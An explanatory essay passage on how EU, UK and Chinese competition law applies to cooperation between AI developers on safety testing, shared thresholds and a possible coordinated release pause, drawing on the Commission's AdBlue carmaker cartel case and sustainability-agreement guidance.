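The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) replaced the 2011 version that Hua and Belfield used. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether their agreements comply. The Commission used to issue comfort letters and formal exemption decisions, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the revised EC Horizontal BERs and HGL* (2023). The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, and in April 2020 it sent a comfort letter to makers of hospital medicines that wanted to cooperate to prevent shortages.

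The European Commission rewrote the information exchange chapter of its guidance to reflect court decisions, according to HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023). Information is riskier to exchange when it is private, recent, about one company and useful for predicting that company's future conduct. An AI developer's planned release date is therefore sensitive in Europe too.

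Standards generally don't restrict competition if all affected competitors can help set them, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standards on fair terms. SAFA, the planned AI standards body, could meet these conditions if it admitted makers of open models. A compulsory standard wouldn't automatically be illegal, but the European Commission would have to examine its effects.

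A separate regulation, the research and development block exemption, automatically exempts many joint research agreements, including joint technical testing. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, as VLAIO's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations* (2023) explains. If six developers each had 15% of a market, any two would exceed the limit with a combined 30%. Their agreement could still be lawful, but they would have to assess it individually. The exemption doesn't cover agreements that limit the parties' output, so it wouldn't protect a joint pause.

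### Specific kinds of AI cooperation

Hua and Belfield examine 14 kinds of cooperation between AI companies. The table summarizes their advice on several that are practical today.

| Cooperation | Main legal risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models or sharing incidents | Rivals learn about each other's technology and plans | Use an independent third party |
| Comparing the computing power used in projects | It reveals a large part of each company's costs | Let a third party collect the figures |
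| Warning rivals before a release | It reveals future products and invites an agreement to delay them | Have a standards body review the release against published criteria |
| Lending staff to a rival | They pass on more than the project requires | Keep them in safety teams, away from sales and strategy |
| Sharing benchmarks | Outsiders can't take part or comply | Make the process open and access fair |
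| Forbidding some releases | It may be a restriction by object | Prefer voluntary guidance or partial release |

Hua and Belfield see a problem with direct testing between rivals. If an independent institute could do the same work, the rivals don't need to exchange secrets, so the exchange may fail the third condition of Article 101(3). Developers could answer that an outsider lacks their skills, which Hua and Belfield leave open. The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic gives that argument some support, since much of its value came from the two companies' different methods. The companies also reduced their legal risk by testing public models and publishing the findings.

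It would still be illegal for developers to pass secrets to one another through an outside tester. And if customers came to expect the tester's certificate, the tester could restrict competition by refusing to test some developers without good reason.

### The carmakers that agreed not to compete on clean exhaust

The European Commission's case against BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, shows how legitimate technical cooperation can turn into a cartel. The companies were developing systems that inject AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides, into diesel exhaust. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the Commission's competition department, says that the companies coordinated tank sizes and the distance between refills from June 2009 to October 2014.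 They also exchanged assumptions about average AdBlue consumption.

This gave each company a good idea of how thoroughly its rivals planned to clean their exhaust. The Commission found that the companies had removed the uncertainty about whether any of them would do more than the law required, EUbusiness reports. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) quotes the EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, as saying that they had the technology to do more. The Commission treated the conduct as a restriction by object because the companies had limited technical development and stopped competing on features that mattered to customers.

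When the European Commission fined car manufacturers for antitrust violations, it didn't determine whether their cars met emission standards (CleanTechnica, *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*). Companies can therefore obey every safety regulation and still break competition law by agreeing with each other not to exceed what the regulations require.

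BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (2021) says that the Commission dropped most of its allegations and that the talks did not influence BMW's products. But Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Uncharted legal territory* (2021) explains that a restriction by object is illegal even if nobody carries it out. The case was the first in which the Commission relied on limits to technical development alone. All three groups settled, so they didn't test the theory in court.

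Volkswagen's fine was about €502 million and BMW's about €373 million, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021). Both fines included a 20% reduction because this kind of case was new. AI developers could hardly expect the same reduction now. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Leniency for the firm that reveals a cartel would also make a secret pause between AI developers less stable, since the first to report it could escape a fine.

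In its letter, the competition department also listed eight forms of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further. The letter is unusually practical guidance, although it isn't a formal Commission decision. The table gives six of the eight forms, with possible equivalents in AI.

| What the carmakers did | Why the department didn't object | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each set it up separately for its own cars | Common software for running safety tests |
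| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | Each could demand more | A minimum test before release |
| Standardized the filler neck | Every bottle and pump would fit | A common format for incident reports |
| Discussed low-fluid warnings | Customers were unlikely to choose a car for its warnings | A common way of telling users about a fault |
| Planned a refill network | They shared only anonymous, combined data | Estimates of total demand for outside testers |
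| Prepared a common position on future laws | They used it only to influence legislation | A joint proposal for AI legislation |

### A safety threshold that nobody tries to exceed

Suppose six developers agree to release a model only if its safeguards block at least 90% of attempts to get help making a pathogen. One of them could reach 99% at greater cost. If that developer remains free to do so, the threshold resembles the carmakers' minimum quality requirements and is probably lawful.

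An agreement among the developers that 90% was enough would look much more like the AdBlue case. The same might be true if they only told one another that they all planned to aim for 90%, because each would then know that it could stop there without falling behind on safety. The US government accused American carmakers of something similar in 1969.

Developers could reply that customers don't choose an AI model for its pathogen safeguards, so there is no competition to restrict. The Commission's competition department accepted a similar argument about the low-fluid warnings. But developers advertise the safety of their models, and businesses and governments may well consider it when choosing a supplier.

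A developer worried about a race to the bottom needs to know that its rivals will maintain a minimum level of safeguards, but not exactly how far they plan to exceed it. Developers can therefore promise to meet that minimum and publish results after release, while keeping their plans for stronger safeguards secret.

### Guidance for agreements in the public interest

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines include a chapter on sustainability agreements, in which competitors cooperate on environmental or social goals. The guidelines don't list preventing AI disasters among those goals, though developers could argue that the definition is broad enough to cover it. An agreement to comply with precise requirements in a binding international treaty generally falls outside Article 101(1). A treaty against AI-assisted bioweapons, the easiest part of Amodei's global plan, could help developers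 cooperate lawfully if its terms were precise enough.

The Commission also created a "soft safe harbor" for sustainability standards. Mills & Reeve and Reed Smith's *ESG* list its six conditions:

- The process is transparent.
- Participation is voluntary.
- Participants can adopt a higher standard.
- They exchange as little sensitive information as possible.
- Any interested competitor can use the standard.
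- The standard doesn't significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market.

Participants may bind themselves to the standard as a minimum, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance*. A common pathogen test could meet all the conditions for a sustainability standard if it cost little. Limits on output don't qualify as sustainability standards, which rules out a pause.

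Developers that wanted to pause would have to rely on Article 101(3), which requires that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. Crowell & Moring's *It's Not Easy Being Green* (2023) warns that this is hard to show when the benefits don't go directly to customers of the products concerned.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has partly solved this problem for climate change. It published draft guidance on environmental agreements in February 2023 and the final version that October. For most such agreements, the CMA counts the benefits to consumers of the products concerned, but for those that fight climate change, it counts the benefits to all British consumers.

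A hypothetical example shows how much it could matter for AI whose benefits a regulator counts. Suppose a country has 60 million people, 12 million of whom use frontier models. A delay costs each user £10, or £120 million in total. It also reduces the chance of a £400 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, an expected benefit of £400 million. If the disaster would affect everyone equally, users get a fifth of that benefit, or £80 million. That is less than the delay costs them, so the delay passes only if the regulator also counts the benefit to non-users.

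The CMA also invites companies to discuss their plans informally, and says it doesn't expect to fine those that do so and follow its advice. It has given such advice to the Fairtrade Foundation and the environmental charity WWF. Informal advice would suit AI developers that want a quick answer about a joint test.

The guidance doesn't cover AI safety, and extending it to a pause would be difficult because there is no accepted estimate of how much risk a three-month delay removes, whereas governments publish estimates of the harm done by a ton of carbon dioxide. The guidance also doesn't stop private claims. A British claim against Mastercard on behalf of 46 million consumers sought £14 billion and settled for £200 million.

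Mondaq's *New EU antitrust guidelines for food agri sustainability agreements* explains that EU law exempts certain agreements on farm products without the usual condition that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits, as long as the restrictions are indispensable. A similar law for AI safety would remove one of the main obstacles to a coordinated delay in Europe, but developers would still have to show that nothing less restrictive would work.

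### Chinese law

China has a comparable exemption. Its Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from jointly limiting output or the development of new technology, and it can apply to conduct abroad that restricts competition in China. Article 20 exempts agreements that improve technology, unify product standards or serve public interests such as environmental protection and disaster relief. To qualify on these grounds, the companies must show that the agreement doesn't severely restrict competition and that consumers share the benefits.

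The article doesn't mention AI safety, but its public-interest examples aren't exhaustive, and China's cabinet, the State Council, can add other grounds for exemption. Whether safety cooperation qualifies will matter most if Chinese developers join an agreement, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. A Chinese developer that joined without a valid exemption could be fined 1% to 10% of its previous year's sales, so it would probably want the government's approval first.
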